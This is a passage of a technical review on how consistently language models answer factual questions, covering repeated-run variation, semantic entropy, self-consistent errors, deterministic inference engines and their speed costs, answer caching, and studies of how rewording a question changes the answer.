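| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.20 | at most about 53% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.52 | at most about 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 23% | 0.36 | at most about 59% |

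Two runs can't agree more often than the most common answer appears, so two runs of GPT-5.4 gave different answers to these questions at least 46% of the time on average. This very high rate comes from sampled answers to questions that the model mostly got wrong, so it is weak evidence about easy questions, such as what the capital of France is.

*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 responses from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. The researchers sent 200 prompts to each service, 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. Every prompt asked for a list, and they excluded questions with a single answer, such as who carried the US flag at the 2014 Olympics. Two responses to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. Answers to objective questions were clearly more stable than answers to subjective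 ones, but the topic made little difference. Because these were complete services with web search, the variation could have come from the search, the model or the company's own experiments.

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked two models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each, at temperature 1. They turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0.5 means unrelated. The answers were therefore similar in overall content, but two long answers could score almost as high and still disagree on an important point, such as whether breastfeeding can transmit the virus.

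Tests done in one sitting may also make a model look more consistent than it is. In early trials for *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which studied how models handle questions that their reference material only partly covers, one case got the same verdicts in nine out of ten runs at temperature zero. Six days later, it got the opposite answer in all three runs. The paper concluded that temperature zero "gave agreement, not stability". It may not even produce agreement. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) repeated a test five times on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero and on nine models that don't let users set the temperature. Claude's results matched across runs no more often than the other models' did.

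### What disagreement reveals

When a model gives several different answers to a question with only one right answer, most of them must be wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, but it also tends to go with correctness. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes a test in which models answered each SimpleQA question 100 times at temperature 1. For every model, answers that appeared more often were more likely to be right. OpenAI's o1-preview was well calibrated, meaning that how often it gave an answer roughly matched how often that answer was right, so an answer that appeared in 70% of runs was right about 70% of the time.

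Estimates of how often a model gives its most common answer tend to be too high when they come from a small number of runs. Suppose a model gives each of two answers 50% of the time. In five runs, one of them must appear at least three times, and the more common answer's share will average 69%. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by using half of their samples to pick the most common answer and the other half to measure how often it appeared.

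Finding the most common answer can also take many runs. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues looked at cases where the two most frequent first items were within 10 percentage points of each other over 50 runs. Eight runs were enough to find the most common item about half the time, and 25 runs only 60% of the time. When one item led by 40 points or more, eight runs were almost always enough.

Frequency describes only the top answer. Semantic entropy measures how widely all the answers are spread, after grouping them by meaning. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes the method, the software samples K answers to the same question and uses a language model to compare them. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The share of answers in group k is pₖ, and the entropy is

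H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

If a model asked ten times for Conti's birthplace answers Florence six times, Rome three times and Naples once, H is 0.90 with natural logarithms. If it answers Florence all ten times, H is 0, even if the wording differs. A measure that compared strings would give ten different phrasings of "Florence" the maximum score, 2.30. But grouping by mutual implication could separate answers that differ only in detail. For example, "Queens" and "New York City" don't conflict as answers about Feynman's birthplace, but the method could put them in different groups because being born in New York City doesn't imply being born in Queens.

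Semantic entropy would flag DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday because all three differ, which is the largest spread three answers can have. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that the measure can detect confabulations, a subset of hallucinations in which wrong answers vary arbitrarily from run to run. The measure doesn't require the right answer, so it can be used on questions that nobody has checked.

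How well disagreement between runs predicts failure depends on the task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested this on agents, which are models that complete tasks in a series of steps. With GPT-4o, disagreement scored 0.661 for detecting failures, meaning that a randomly chosen failure showed more disagreement than a randomly chosen success about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

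### Errors that come back every time

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model repeats in every run. Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, although *HalluScan* says that low entropy suggests "factual grounding". As *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out, the score depends only on the model's own output probabilities. If those favour "Warrington" strongly enough, more samples will only repeat that answer.

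Consistent errors are common. In the IBM study, Llama-3.3-70B's answers at temperature 0.3 were consistent and right on 80% of the general-knowledge questions, consistent but wrong on 18%, and inconsistent and wrong on 1%. A user who distrusted only the inconsistent answers would therefore have caught about one in nineteen of its errors. At the same temperature, BioMistral-7B, a small model trained on medical text, answered about three quarters of the medical questions consistently, and roughly two thirds of those answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 was also more consistent than accurate on SimpleQA, where its most common answer had an average share of 83.5% but was right only 48% of the time.

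*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls wrong answers that a model repeats across runs "self-consistent errors". As models got larger, errors that varied between runs became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose. A larger model can therefore be more accurate overall but have a higher proportion of its errors go unexposed by repetition. All four types of detector in the study had trouble with self-consistent errors. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), detectors based on consistency do worse than chance on them. This makes sense, because such detectors rate an error that never varies as more trustworthy than a correct answer that varies a little.

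Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes answers more consistent. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems in several versions, five times each, at temperature zero. Answers changed about 0.6 to 0.7 times on average over the five attempts, and 52.5% of them were correct. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models switched between answers. But Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that reasoning made two independent wrong answers more likely to match in all ten comparisons. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in the same models, which isolates its effect better than comparing different models. The switching that Akimitsu saw may have come from other differences between the models, or from the many extra tokens that reasoning models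 write at temperature zero. Neither study tested simple recall of facts.

Taking a majority vote over many runs, a technique called self-consistency, makes answers steadier but can make them less accurate. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, a majority vote over eleven runs is wrong about 75% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems it gave to small models. Two signals that take little compute, the level of agreement and the entropy of the tokens, failed to identify which problems to vote on.

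Some repeated errors come from the test's format. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) had several people run the same hard science questions on GPT-4.1. On 28% of the questions, the model was unanimously wrong for every person. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, the model's majority choice had the same content as before in only 56% of cases, so part of the agreement came from a preference for a position in the list. A few questions also appeared to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked correct.

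Asking a different model can expose errors that repetition misses. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that the errors a model repeats across runs often differ from those of other models, and that a detector caught many more of them when it also used a second model's internal activity. But two models that each answer consistently can disagree without either being wrong. When Busch-Geertsema's team asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every response, while Perplexity named the same three other sports every time.

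## Can model inference be made repeatable, and what does it cost?

Anyone who runs a model on their own servers can remove the variation caused by rounding. The batch-invariant routines that made all 1,000 Feynman texts identical do this by fixing the order of addition. This slows the model down, because servers normally change the order to keep their GPUs busy. Engineers have since looked for faster ways to get the same result.

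### Fixing the order of addition

Most of a language model's kernels, the routines that run on a GPU, process each number separately, so the rest of the batch can't affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab had to replace only the kernels that add numbers together, which handle normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalisation rescales the row of numbers that represents a token, using the sum of their squares. When there are fewer tokens than cores, the standard kernel may split a row between cores. The batch-invariant kernel never splits a row, so the spare cores stay idle. This loses little time, since small batches run quickly anyway.

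For matrix multiplication, the lab used one way of dividing the work and one chip instruction for every batch size. Its kernels were about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library and did badly with very small batches, which fill only a little of the large block of numbers that the instruction processes. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss of speed, 63%, on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B. In that test, NVIDIA's library used newer features of the GPU that the lab's kernels did not.

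Attention is harder to make repeatable. For each token it writes, the model computes a weighted sum over stored entries for all the earlier tokens. The standard kernel divides this sum into as many pieces as it needs to occupy the GPU. It might divide 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250, or into two pieces of 500 on a busier server, and the subtotals would round differently. The lab therefore fixed the size of the pieces and let their number vary. With a size of 256, the 1,000 entries always form pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232, however many cores are free.

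The software must also put the entries for new tokens into the cache before it starts adding. Otherwise a new piece begins wherever the cached part of the prompt ends, which is why the 128-token prompt described earlier needed five subtotals instead of four.

### What it costs in speed

To measure the slowdown, the lab ran 1,000 requests through Qwen3-8B on a single GPU, generating about 100 tokens for each. The open-source serving engine vLLM took 26 seconds with its default kernels and 55 seconds with unoptimised batch-invariant ones. An improved attention kernel cut the 55 seconds to 42, still 62% longer than the default. The developers of SGLang, another open-source engine, built on the lab's kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's version.

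The slowdown can be much greater on larger systems. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran two models on four GPUs and found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. Overload explains part of this, because a slower engine builds up a queue when requests keep arriving at the same rate.

Xin and colleagues' own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The batch affects the numbers because the engine chooses the kernel and its settings based on batch size. Detent finds the few settings that depend on the batch and fixes their values before the server starts. Choosing good values for one kind of traffic took 10 to 20 minutes. If the traffic later changes, keeping the old settings can make answers take up to about four times as long as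 they would with the right ones. Retuning the server may also change some answers, since new settings can change the order in which numbers are added.

Xin and colleagues also ran the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test through SGLang at three levels of traffic, using greedy decoding. In standard mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed with the traffic on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5%. In the slower deterministic mode, the text never changed. Making the output repeatable did not improve accuracy, which was about 94% in both modes.

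### Generating first and checking afterwards

LLM-42, the system Gond and colleagues built, keeps the standard kernels for most of the work. Most of these kernels add in the same order whenever their input has the same shape, so a computation on a fixed number of tokens is repeatable. LLM-42 uses this to check text that the engine has already generated:

1. The engine generates a few dozen tokens at full speed, batching the request with whatever else is waiting, and holds them back from the user.
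2. It replays a fixed-size window of these tokens through the model, adding dummy tokens if there are too few. The replay shows which token the model would choose at each position under a fixed order of addition.
3. It releases the tokens that match, up to the first mismatch, plus the replay's own choice for the next position.
4. It rolls back the rest by deleting them, and starts generating again from the last released token.

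Suppose the text so far ends with "born in" and the engine's fast pass adds "New York City". If the replay produces "Queens" after "in", LLM-42 releases "Queens", deletes "New York City" and continues from there. Each replay releases at least one token, so the process cannot get stuck. LLM-42 also overwrites the stored attention entries with those from the replay. Otherwise, rounding errors from the fast pass could affect later tokens even when every token had matched.

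The method is practical because mismatches are rare. Gond and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer 350 requests one at a time, writing 512 tokens for each, and then reran them with several in progress at once. The first few hundred tokens were usually identical, and some answers matched completely. After the first difference, however, most answers had almost no further run of matching tokens. One extra word can shift every later token out of position, so these mismatches don't necessarily mean the answers disagreed about facts.

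Checking a longer window takes less work per token but wastes more work after a mismatch. The engine recomputed about 7% of its tokens with 32-token windows and 46% with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together.

Unlike SGLang's deterministic mode, which slows every request in the batch, LLM-42 can check only the requests that need to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues compared the two by adding an eleventh request to a server that was already handling ten:

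| Requests on the server | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- |
| 10 ordinary requests | 845 |
| 11 ordinary requests | 931 |
| 11 requests, one of which must be repeatable, in SGLang's deterministic mode | 415 |
| The same 11 requests with LLM-42 | 911 |

The advantage shrinks as more users ask for repeatable answers. When Xin and colleagues ran LLM-42 on a newer version of SGLang, it was slower than Detent for live traffic even when only 2% of requests needed to be repeatable, and it took about four to five times as long when all of them did. The prototype also pauses every request during a check and cannot reuse cached prompts.

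*CoRun* (2026) uses the same property of standard kernels more directly. It pads batches to a fixed shape, so a token gets the same result wherever it sits in the batch.

### Calculating with more digits

Yuan and colleagues proposed making the rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token. Running a model entirely in FP32 does this but takes twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer's weights to 32 bits just before using them. It used 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged across batch sizes and GPU setups, compared with over 90% in bfloat16.

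LayerCast makes differences rare but does not rule them out. Cooper and colleagues found that its numbers still changed with the batch size. In their tests on a single type of GPU, these changes never altered the text, but up to 0.5% of problems got different text on different types of GPU. The researchers also showed that more digits cannot bring the rate to zero, because among near-ties, the share of tokens whose lead is smaller than some amount x is roughly proportional to x. Making the errors ten times smaller therefore prevents only about nine in ten changes.

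Their own system, ReproFuse, uses FP32 and also fixes the order of addition. Its matrix multiplications gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, which ordinary batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee. It was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, because it moves the weights through memory as 16-bit values and converts them inside the chip. For one GSM8K problem, the model still produced different text on one type of GPU, though the final answer was the same. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace.

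### How far the deterministic modes can be trusted

Both vLLM and SGLang leave their deterministic modes off by default. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta and lists the models its developers have tested, including versions of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Llama 3. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes its mode as "fully deterministic".

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked both modes by comparing logits bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM passed all 784 comparisons with each of two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. SGLang also passed them all with FlashAttention 3, but with Triton it failed most of one type of test. With Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that is not on vLLM's tested list, every combination had failures in every type of test. The table shows how many comparisons matched for Gemma:

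| Deterministic mode and attention kernel | Different batch (of 296) | Prompt processed in different chunks (of 90) | Text generated or supplied as a prompt (of 384) | Prompt partly cached (of 14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

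The test of generated text matters in conversations, where a model's first reply becomes part of the prompt for its second. The server may have kept the stored entries for that reply, or it may need to compute them again. If the two methods give different numbers, the second reply can depend on how much memory the server had free. But a mismatch in the logits usually doesn't change a word, and Qin and colleagues say the failures they report are not necessarily bugs.

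They also precisely define what an engine should guarantee. Two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random number generator must get identical logits and tokens at every position that both answers reach. The guarantee applies to a fixed model and deployment, which covers the weights, the number format, and any hardware or software that affects the result. Updating the engine or moving to a different type of GPU can therefore change answers without breaking the guarantee. Changing the date in the system prompt can too, because it changes the prompt. The definition does not require correct answers, so an engine that made the same arithmetic mistake every time would satisfy it.

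### Does a fixed answer hide too much?

An engine can be repeatable without using greedy decoding. SGLang lets each request carry a seed and uses 42 if the user doesn't supply one. As Gond and colleagues describe it, the software uses the seed to generate a noise value gᵢ for each token i and then picks the token with the largest value of

uᵢ/τ + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln rᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the logit, τ is the temperature and rᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the seed. Over many seeds, this selects each token in proportion to its softmax probability, but the same seed and logits always give the same token. Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers in SGLang's version changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which excludes the least probable tokens.

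In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making bitwise determinism the default goal, because returning one fixed answer hides the other answers a language model considers possible. In their tests, some models looked perfectly reliable when judged by one deterministic answer to a standard prompt but often failed when the prompt was reworded. Some dangerous outputs appeared only after repeated sampling. The researchers would prefer inference engines to keep the frequencies of different answers stable, even if individual answers vary.

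This is a good argument against judging a model by a single greedy answer, but not against using batch-invariant kernels. With these kernels, a researcher can sample 50 answers with 50 seeds, and someone else with the same setup can reproduce all 50. Rounding errors are also a poor way to discover the range of a model's answers, because at temperature zero they change the choice of token only when the top candidates are nearly tied, and they depend partly on server traffic.

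The objection is right that fixing the answer to a factual question loses information. If BERT-large always answered "Rome" for Conti's birthplace, users could not tell that it gave Florence the same probability. An operator can avoid this by showing the probabilities, or the results from several seeds, next to the fixed answer.

### What commercial services promise

Users of a commercial service can't choose its kernels, so they have to rely on the provider's promises, which are weaker than what the open engines offer. Anthropic tells developers not to expect full determinism even at temperature zero. Joshi and colleagues report that OpenAI, in its 2024 documentation, promised only "mostly consistent" results for requests with the same seed and settings. OpenAI also returned a code, the system fingerprint, to help developers track changes on its side. A changed fingerprint can explain why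 an answer changed, but it doesn't let the developer go back to the old system.

### Which differences matter?

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that companies using a model as one step in a larger process should worry only about differences that affect later steps. Before running the model, they would list the properties of the result that the process depends on. If π(y) stands for those properties of a result y, two results are equivalent when

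π(y) = π(y′)

A result then moves forward only if it passes a check with fixed conditions. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI agent adds a test for invalid bank account numbers to a payment system. Two runs produce different code that passes every check, so the process treats them as equivalent. Another run uses a software library the company hasn't approved, so its code fails the check.

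In the Feynman experiment, this would make "Queens, New York" and "New York City" equivalent on a form that asks for a city of birth, but not on one that asks for a borough. Many wording changes between runs are harmless in this way, and a company can save money by not preventing them.

The approach works less well when the facts might differ. Mandl and colleagues recommend letting a model act on its own mainly where a result is much easier to check than to produce, as with code that has existing tests. A program can check that a birthplace is the name of a city, but both Rome and Florence would pass. To check that the city is correct, it needs the answer from another source. A check also misses any property that nobody listed. In the payment example, the requirements don't cover lowercase letters in account numbers, so one accepted version might allow them and another might not.

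### Saving the answer

Saving an answer is the cheapest way to repeat it. An answer cache stores each prompt with its reply. When the same prompt arrives again, the software returns the saved reply without running the model, so the reply stays the same despite sampling, rounding, or a change of GPU or model. A prompt cache saves only intermediate results, so the model still has to generate a new answer.

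An answer cache also preserves mistakes. If GPT-3 answered the question about Turing's birthplace at temperature 1, the cache would have about a one in six chance of saving something other than "London". Everyone who later sent the same prompt would get that reply until it expired or somebody deleted it. A correct answer can also go out of date while cached.

Such a cache is keyed on the exact string, not the fact the user wants. That string can include hidden text, such as the date in Llama 3.2's standard template, so a cache keyed on the full prompt would find no match when a question was repeated the next day. A cache keyed only on the user's latest message would avoid this problem, but it could give the same reply to "Where was he born?" in conversations about two different people.

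Even a missing question mark creates a new cache key unless the software removes such differences first. If the cache holds a reply to "Where was Alan Turing born?" and a user asks "What is Alan Turing's birthplace?", the model has to generate a new answer, which may differ from the saved one even if inference is bitwise deterministic.

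## How often does rewording a question change the answer?

Researchers measure paraphrase consistency by writing several versions of each question, checking that the versions mean the same thing, and comparing the model's answers. Early tests used fill-in-the-blank sentences.

### ParaRel and its follow-up

LAMA, the 2019 test of BERT's factual knowledge, used one template per relation. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) expanded LAMA into ParaRel, which has 328 templates for 38 relations. For a relation with n templates, the consistency score is the share of the n(n − 1)/2 template pairs that get the same answer.

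BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam. But it gave Madagascar when the wording was "native to" and Luxembourg when it was "-born person", so no two of its three answers agreed. The last two wordings also suit a country, which may have made the model less likely to name a city, but both countries were wrong.

Across the 31 relations with only one right answer, BERT-large gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs. It got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's own templates, but only 29.5% right no matter which template was used. These scores are inflated because the model could choose only from a list of answers that fit the relation. Always giving the relation's most common answer would have scored 100% for consistency and 23.1% for accuracy.

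Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form…*, used a cleaned-up ParaRel to test newer models. Increasing Meta's LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion parameters raised its consistency only from 67% to 71%. Atlas, a model with just 330 million parameters that fetches 20 Wikipedia passages before it answers, scored 74%, but only 60% without the passages. When the researchers gave Atlas the same relevant passages for every wording, it scored 79%, so the remaining disagreements arose after the search.

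Awkward sentences such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh" also affected the consistency of every model. Some of the disagreement came from the scoring, which treated "Glasgow" and "Scotland" as different birthplaces.

Since chat models arrived, tests have had to cover full questions, free-text answers and cases where the model declines to answer.

### Thirteen chat models

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 such models with greedy decoding. Four were from OpenAI, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the rest were open Llama and Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers sampled questions from four benchmarks: 1,129 from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA (which targets popular misconceptions), 989 from the mathematics test GSM8K, and 152 from another mathematics test, MATH-500.

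GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings. Each prompt asked for a particular kind of change, such as reordering the clauses or adopting a casual tone. A rewording had to pass three filters:

1. Its word overlap with the original had to be below 80%.
2. GPT-4.1-mini had to judge that both versions asked for the same thing.
3. A separate model, trained to recognise when one sentence implies another, had to find that each version implied the other.

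Five people then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 96.9% of the SimpleQA pairs and 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs. If 3.1% of rewordings were faulty and each question had eight rewordings, about 22% of questions would have at least one faulty version. Bad rewordings therefore affect measures that require a right answer to every wording much more than they affect averages.

The study compares four kinds of accuracy:

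- Original accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in the benchmark's own wording.
- Average accuracy is the share of wordings it gets right, averaged over the questions.
- Any-paraphrase accuracy is the share of questions it gets right in at least one wording.
- All-paraphrase accuracy is the share it gets right in every wording.

Suppose a model answers five questions in four wordings each:

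| Question | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of France | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Turing's birthplace | London | London | London | Cambridge (wrong) |
| Conti's birthplace | Florence | Rome (wrong) | Naples (wrong) | Florence |
| Feynman's year of birth | 1919 (wrong) | 1918 | 1918 | 1918 |
| Town where Turing died | Warrington (wrong) | Manchester (wrong) | Warrington (wrong) | Manchester (wrong) |

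Every column has three right answers, so original and average accuracy are both 60%, and a test using any one of these wordings throughout would give the same score. But any-paraphrase accuracy is 80%, and all-paraphrase accuracy is 20% because the model gets only the capital of France right in every wording.

Faghih and colleagues also report a mismatch rate, the share of questions whose most common result across the rewordings differs from the result for the original wording. Here it is 40%. After rewording, the answers about Conti's birthplace go from right to mostly wrong, and those about Feynman's year of birth go from wrong to right.

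### Steady scores, changing answers

The real results show the same pattern. This table gives the figures for four of the models on the two factual benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Questions | Original | Average | Any paraphrase | All paraphrases | Mismatch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 1,040 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 1,046 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 31.0% | 7.6% | 19.1% |
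| SimpleQA, Qwen3-32B | 1,024 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 15.0% |
| SimpleQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,115 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 405 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% | 9.1% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4o | 396 | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% | 16.4% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-32B | 388 | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% | 13.7% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 385 | 30.9% | 28.8% | 47.8% | 15.3% | 19.0% |

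The any-paraphrase figures seem to leave out the original wording. Including it would raise GPT-4.1's figure on SimpleQA from 49.2% to about 51%.

GPT-4.1 got about 398 of 1,040 SimpleQA questions right in the original wording. When the questions were reworded, its answers to about 45 of these were mostly not right, while its answers to about 46 others became mostly right, so accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

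Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest mismatch rate on SimpleQA because it declined to answer 96% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, where it attempted more than half of the questions, its mismatch rate was the highest of the four models.

Faghih and colleagues treat any-paraphrase accuracy as an estimate of what a model has stored, because a model is very unlikely to guess the right answer. This reasoning is convincing if a model guesses among thousands of cities, but less so if it has narrowed them down to two. A model that picked Rome or Florence at random for each of eight wordings would be right at least once 99.6% of the time and right every time only 0.4% of the time. More rewordings would widen this gap even if the model had stored nothing new. Explaining why a model can miss a fact it has stored requires evidence from inside the model.

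### Changes that the labels hide

The study used four language models as judges to label each factual answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, rather than comparing the answers directly. A label counted only if at least three judges agreed, including both of OpenAI's, which is presumably why the number of questions differs between the models being tested.

In the invented example, the town where Turing died always gets the label "incorrect", although the answer alternates between Warrington and Manchester. The labels therefore miss any switch between two wrong answers. The mathematics results give an idea of how much this matters, because there the researchers also compared the numbers themselves:

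| Benchmark and model | Two wordings get different labels | Two wordings get different numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1 | 8% | 10% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 17% | 29% |
| MATH-500, GPT-4.1 | 3% | 5% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3-8B | 11% | 45% |

The labels hide more changes in a model's answers when it is often wrong than when it is nearly always right, because different wrong answers can get the same label. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's answers to two wordings of a question got different labels 14% of the time, so its paraphrase consistency was at most about 86%. It could have been much lower, because the model answered about half of the questions incorrectly.

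The labels do capture switches between answering and declining. In roughly 104 of GPT-4o's about 200 mismatches on SimpleQA, it gave a wrong answer in one case and declined in the other. A reader who cares only about contradictions may want to exclude these, but they count as failures for a lookup, which should not return a record for one wording and "not found" for another.

### Was it the wording or the run?

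Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding so that they could attribute changes in the answers to wording rather than sampling. But they report no control that repeated identical prompts. Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers varied between identical runs even at temperature zero, so some of the changes that Faghih and colleagues attribute to rewording may be run-to-run noise.

A control would compare how often two wordings agree with how often one wording agrees with itself. Suppose the first wording gives answer i with probability pᵢ and the second gives it with probability qᵢ. The average agreement between repeats, minus the agreement between wordings, is

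½ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The effect of rewording is the agreement rate between repeats of the same wording minus the rate between different wordings. It is zero when rewording doesn't change the probabilities, however noisy the answers are. If one wording gives Florence 60% and Rome 40%, and another reverses them, repeats of either wording agree 52% of the time and the two wordings agree 48% of the time, so the wording accounts for only 4 points of disagreement. Under greedy decoding without noise, one wording would always give Florence and the other always Rome, so they would never agree.

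Noise can make raw disagreement look like a wording effect, and subtracting it can hide a real effect. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, points out the second problem. It repeated every prompt exactly, and one grading model gave a different judgment on more than a fifth of the repeats. *Compared to What?* (2026), which altered medical prompts, likewise required a change to have a larger effect than repeating the original prompt.

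*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score its progress. Repeating an identical request ten times gave an average standard deviation of 0.09, while rewording the instruction gave 0.52. This suggests wording can matter much more than random variation, though scoring a robot is very different from recalling a fact such as a birthplace.

### Stronger models and harder rewordings

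The newest of the 13 models in the Faghih study's main tests, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, date from the spring of 2025. Averaged over all four benchmarks, larger Qwen3 models were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned before answering. But while reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's mismatch rate from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA, it raised the rate from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA, which mostly tests recall of obscure facts. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions also became less stable on SimpleQA with reasoning.

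Results for models released in 2026 are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, with deliberately difficult rewordings. The researchers trained a small model to rewrite questions so that another model would get them wrong, and rewarded it only if a judge model found the meaning unchanged. The small model's instructions suggested tricks such as double negatives and archaic language.

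GPT-5 correctly answered 5,437 of 9,910 questions from SimpleQuestions, a set of questions about single facts. After one hard rewording, it got 9.9% of those 5,437 wrong. When it was given five rewordings of each question, it got at least one wrong for 26.0% of the questions. If the failures had been independent, that figure would have been about 41%, so they were concentrated in a smaller group of questions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer after one rewording for 6.2% of the 645 questions it had got right, compared with 55% for Llama-3.1-8B.

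These rates don't estimate what ordinary users would see. The test counts only right answers that become wrong. Some rewordings may also have changed the question's meaning. The judge model accepted 87.5% of the first rewordings on TruthfulQA, while people who checked a sample of 100 accepted 83%. That gap is nearly as large as GPT-5's failure rate on the benchmark, so faulty rewordings might explain many of its failures.

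### Does formatting matter as much?

Testers can also keep the question's wording and change the instructions or layout around it, for example by numbering the answer options instead of lettering them. According to Faghih and colleagues, Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that trivial formatting changes could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. The researchers tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. One common method scores multiple-choice questions using only the probability the model gives each option, without letting it write an answer. By this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and another model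 graded them, the standard deviation was half a point.

This is strong evidence against trusting large swings from rigid scoring, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable. Better evidence of stability comes from a test in which people checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions, each asked using 12 templates. For 88% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong.

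Hua and colleagues take this as a sign of stability. The Faghih study reports instability, even though its figure for the same model is almost identical, with GPT-4.1-mini always right or always wrong on roughly 85% of SimpleQA questions. On most of those questions, the model was wrong in every wording. It got about 23% of all the questions right in at least one wording but only 8.4% right in every wording, so for nearly two thirds of the questions it could sometimes answer, whether it was right depended on the wording. The two papers differ less in their data than in whether they count a question the model always gets wrong as a success for consistency.

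### Rewording inside the system

If one wording of a question fails and another works, a system could try several before it answers. Faghih and colleagues tested a simple version of this on part of SimpleQA by having the model write several paraphrases of each question and then give a single answer. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models (from 39.4% to 41.8% for GPT-4.1, for example) but fell for GPT-4o.

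For some models, the gain came from attempting more questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. The experiment didn't test whether users who started from different wordings would now get the same answer.

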